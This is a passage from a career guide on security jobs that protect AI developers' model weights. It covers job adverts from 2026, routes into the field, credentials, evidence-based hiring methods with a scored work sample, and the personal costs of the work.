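The field has also grown. Zabel and Muehlhauser put demand in 2019 at roughly 3 to 15 specialists and thought demand would more likely than not exceed 25 within ten years. Chaver estimates that about 120 people have significantly advanced the most neglected areas, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 working full-time. The two counts measure different things, because Chaver's includes researchers who work on containing AI systems, but the field has probably grown more than Zabel and Muehlhauser forecast.

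People still disagree about whether staff need to care about catastrophic risk. In the comments under Bloomfield's review, one reader asked why an organisation couldn't simply explain its concerns to an ordinary contractor. Someone replied that a company with altruistic goals had done so, but its contractors still wrote policies in which they told staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale. The same person described a security chief at a large technology company who suggested that AI developers buy insurance against a leak of dangerous technology.

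The first reader then suggested that a few advisers who could brief contractors might be enough. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that whoever decides which losses count must understand the harm to outsiders, while an engineer can install security keys well whatever their motive.

### Fourteen adverts from 2026

The sample below covers jobs advertised between February and September 2026 on employers' careers pages and on job boards that repost their adverts. It was chosen to include a variety of roles and employers, so it can't show how common any requirement is.

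The job postings include Prime Intellect's *Member of Technical Staff*, which is the first security hire at a small developer, and a post at Security Level 5 from Effective Altruism's job board. Two are for offensive security posts at The Alan Turing Institute in London. Four come from American nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory advertised for a *Cyber Insider Threat Analyst 3* and a counter-surveillance job, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory advertised for a *Counterintelligence Officer* (2026) and an *FIE Operations Cyber Security Manager* (2026).

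A dash means the sample has no information on that point, so the employer may still have a requirement. Q is the Energy Department's high-level clearance, and SCI is access to especially restricted intelligence. SC is a mid-level British clearance, and DV is a stricter one.

| Advert | Experience | Main skills | Degree | Clearance and nationality | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, software security engineer, August | 8+ years | Programming, cryptography, access control | Bachelor's or equivalent | None named; sponsors visas where it can | $405,000–485,000 |
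| Anthropic, insider-risk investigator, August | 5–8 years; 3–5 of interviewing | Interviews, log analysis | Bachelor's or equivalent | None named; sponsors visas where it can | $245,000–305,000 |
| OpenAI, insider-threat engineer, September | 5+ years | Scripting, leading incidents | None named | None named | $266,000–385,000 plus equity |
| OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security*, September | None named | Cloud systems, data centres | None named | None named | $266,000–445,000 plus equity |
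| OpenAI, senior investigator, March | – | Long, complex investigations | – | – | $383,000–500,000 |
| Prime Intellect, first security hire, September | 5+ years | Cloud systems, Python, Rust or similar | – | – | $180,000–350,000 |
| Security Level 5, standards lead, July | – | Writing technical standards | – | – | $200,000–240,000 |
| AI Security Institute, security engineer, July | None named | Software and cloud engineering | None named | SC; normally five years in the UK | £65,000–145,000 |
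| The Alan Turing Institute, researcher, June | – | Offensive security | – | Eligible for DV | £45,505–51,465 |
| The Alan Turing Institute, team lead, June | – | Offensive security | – | Eligible for DV | £70,179–85,000 |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory, insider-threat analyst, July | – | Counterintelligence analysis | – | – | $117,200–195,400 |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory, counter-surveillance, August | 8 years | Finding technical surveillance | Technical bachelor's or equivalent | Q or Top Secret desired | – |
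| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, counterintelligence officer, April | – | Counterintelligence | – | Q with SCI; US citizens only | – |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cyber security manager, February | – | Managing cyber security | – | Active Q or Top Secret, with SCI | – |

OpenAI's lowest salary for an insider-threat engineer is 36% higher than Los Alamos's highest for an insider-threat analyst, excluding equity. The jobs are not identical and living costs differ, but public bodies clearly can't compete on pay. They can offer work on classified material and, in some cases, a clearance.

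Clearance requirements differ between posts. At Livermore, the counterintelligence officer can go through the checks after an offer, but the cyber security manager must already hold a clearance. The advert for the British post gives five years' residence as the norm for SC, but the AI Security Institute's general guidance says that two or more years of recent residence are usually enough, so an applicant who has lived in Britain for three years could reasonably ask whether they qualify. The institute says it can hire almost all nationalities for technical roles, although some posts require vetting.

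Senior posts can require much more experience than the table suggests. *Data Center Security Technical Lead*, an OpenAI advert from November 2025, requires at least 15 years in security, ten of them leading large infrastructure or data-centre programmes.

### Three ways in

The durations here are rough estimates, since nobody has published figures on how long these moves take.

A mid-career engineer with nine years' experience securing a cloud company could move into this work within three to nine months. 80,000 Hours advises such people to start applying immediately and study at the same time. A good first project would be a small server that answers questions using a freely available model but limits how much data can leave. The engineer would invite two friends to try to copy the model's weights, then publish what the friends managed to take and how the design changed. This would show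 an employer whether the design works and how the engineer responds to failure.

An engineer from outside security needs longer to prepare. One reader of Zabel and Muehlhauser's post replied that the post had led them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer inside Google. Such a rotation lets someone try the work without resigning.

An analyst who leaves government after eight years of studying one country's hackers might need six months to two years to prepare. A threat intelligence team may value the analyst's knowledge of those hackers immediately. Insider-risk work could take longer to enter, because Anthropic's August advert for an investigator requires at least one or two years in the private sector. A version online in April did not include this requirement. A job at a bank or a security firm would satisfy it.

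For a first project, the analyst could write four pages on one state group, using only public sources, and end with three changes that a 300-person AI company should make. The former employer's review office may have to clear it before publication. The recommendations matter most, because a government analyst may be used to handing reports to someone else who decides what to do.

**A student** should expect to take about six to nine years to get from the start of a degree to a mid-level post at a developer. This includes three or four years of study, with a part-time IT job or internship, and then three to five years in a defensive role at an organisation with good security. Students at American universities could consider Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Cybersecurity Graduate Intern* (2026), a summer programme that requires no clearance but is open only to US citizens, permanent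 residents and certain others. Bloomfield says people without a degree can start in IT support or software.

A student could monitor a small home network for a month, write a rule that detects unusual copying, and have a friend stage a data theft on an unannounced day. The write-up should include how long detection took and how many false alarms the rule raised, because an honest report of 40 false alarms would be more impressive than a claim of perfect detection.

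Advisers disagree about how soon a student should specialise. 80,000 Hours now suggests quickly becoming expert in one narrow subfield, because the work is urgent. Bloomfield recommended a broad defensive job first and warned that small organisations may be poor places to train. Early specialisation makes sense for research, but someone who hopes to be an institute's only security officer needs broad experience.

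### What credentials prove

A certificate earned in a written exam shows that someone knows the vocabulary and finished a course. A practical exam such as OSCP, in which candidates break into test machines, is better evidence of skill. Bloomfield considers certificates optional but useful for getting a first job, particularly for someone without a degree, and sees little value in most product-specific ones. Certificates matter much less for someone with eight years of work to discuss.

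A selective fellowship that ends in a finished project, with a mentor who can describe how the fellow worked, may be worth as much as a junior job. The MATS fellowship programme has a stream, run by the SL5 Task Force, for strong technical people who want to lead research or an organisation. A week-long bootcamp shows little beyond interest, though it may be the fastest way for an experienced engineer to find out which AI problems suit them.

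A security clearance shows that a government investigated someone's past and found no sufficient reason to refuse it. A clearance doesn't measure skill, but it can let the holder receive classified warnings. At least one Anthropic advert for a security job mentions a Top Secret clearance, apparently as an advantage. Applicants generally can't get a clearance on their own, so an employer that requires one is mostly limited to people who have worked for the state or its contractors.

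### How employers can choose

General research on hiring can help where the security field has no evidence of its own. In 2022, the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues reanalysed decades of studies to measure how closely each selection method's results matched later job performance. On a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation), structured interviews scored about 0.42, work samples 0.33, unstructured interviews 0.19, and years of experience close to zero.

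If scores and performance both follow the usual bell curve, a correlation of *r* means that someone who scores above the median has a chance of

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

of also performing above the median. That gives about 64% for a structured interview, 61% for a work sample and 56% for an unstructured interview, when a coin toss would give 50%. Even the best method leaves plenty of room for mistakes, so an employer should combine several and use a trial period.

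The weak result for years of experience gives little support for job adverts requiring five or eight years. But the result is an average across many occupations and concerns only the length of experience, so it does not show that having dealt with a state attacker before is useless. Employers would do better to describe the experience they need, such as "has led the response to a serious intrusion", than to count years.

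In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions, and the interviewers score each answer against written examples. They might ask the candidate to describe a time they refused a request from a senior colleague, or discovered that a control they had built did not work. Interviewers should score the answers separately before discussing them, because otherwise they will tend to adopt the opinion of the most senior interviewer.

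A work sample for an analyst or a small institute's security officer could take 90 minutes. The candidate receives four pages about an invented AI developer: a list of where it keeps its model weights, a sketch of its network, 40 lines of access records and a message from a researcher. The researcher, who mentions being away at a conference, wants to send the model to an outside tester by Friday. The access records include a login from an unfamiliar city and an entry for a copy of the weights that isn't on the list. The candidate writes one page to the chief executive with a decision, the first three actions and the main open question.

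| What the markers look for | Points | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the unlisted copy | 20 | Trusts the list | Compares the list with the records and asks who made the copy |
| Weighing evidence | 25 | Announces a foreign attack | Sees that the conference may explain the login, and telephones to check |
| Choosing first actions | 25 | Lists twenty measures | Deals with the most dangerous route first and says who will do it |
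| Respecting the research | 15 | Refuses the request outright | Offers testing on the company's own machines by Friday |
| Writing clearly | 15 | Only a specialist could follow it | The chief executive could act on it today |

Two people should mark each answer without knowing whose it is. If their totals differ by more than 15 points, they should compare their reasons and improve the wording of the criteria. The employer should also try the exercise on a few current staff, because if a respected analyst does badly, the exercise may be flawed. Finalists should be paid for their time. The exercise should use only invented details, since a state could send a candidate just to learn about the real defences.

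Candidates might use an AI model to help write the page, and many would use one in the job. The employer could supervise the exercise, or allow AI and then question the candidate about the answer for 20 minutes. The AI Security Institute permits AI tools in written applications but requires every example to be true and to come from the applicant's own experience.

References work best when the employer asks about specific events. A colleague who depended on the candidate during an incident can say what the candidate did in the first hour, and a junior colleague can say how the candidate treated people who made mistakes. A favorable reference can't replace a separate check of the candidate's identity and loyalties.

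A small institute that can't judge technical answers has the same problem as Open Philanthropy in 2018. It could pay an experienced security engineer from another organisation for two days to help write and mark the exercise. The engineer should advise on candidates' skill and leave the hiring decision to the people who will work with the new colleague.

### Poor fits and personal costs

This work suits people who can care about a danger for years without seeing it. Someone who needs visible success may be miserable, because a prevented theft looks the same as one nobody attempted. People who enjoy catching others out make poor insider-risk investigators, and people who can't bear to lose an argument will struggle in jobs where managers sometimes accept a risk against their advice. 80,000 Hours adds that in a young field, much of what people build may get little use.

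People in small organisations often work in isolation, and 80,000 Hours says that people in the field should be comfortable with little management or feedback. A monthly conversation with someone in a similar role at another organisation would help, as long as both know what they may not discuss.

Secrecy makes the isolation worse. Zabel and Muehlhauser list discretion and comfort with long periods of confidential work among the qualities they looked for. An investigator may spend a month suspecting someone they eat lunch with, and can't talk about it at home. Staff may also leave after five years with little they can show their next employer. Employers can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on a public description of the work and by letting staff publish methods that reveal nothing about particular defences.

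On-call duty is a more predictable burden. In a rota of six people who each take a week at a time, everyone is on call for almost nine weeks a year. With three people it is more than 17, and an institute's only security officer is never completely off duty unless the institute pays for outside cover. Anthropic warns applicants for one threat investigation job that they may have to respond at weekends and on holidays, and may see violent, sexual or psychologically disturbing material. Employers should give staff time off after a bad night and let them move to other work without harm to their careers.

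Security staff can become targets themselves, since they know where the defences are weak. An intruder may try their home computers or private email, and a recruiter may approach them at a conference. Their families may have to accept restrictions on travel or on what they post online. Employers should explain all this before making an offer, leave candidates free to decline, and pay for protection at home.

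Switching into this work is still a career risk, though a smaller one than it was. In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser advised people to switch only if they could accept not finding a directly relevant job within a couple of years. Ordinary companies also want security skills, so someone who trains and never joins a high-consequence organisation should still be able to earn a good living.
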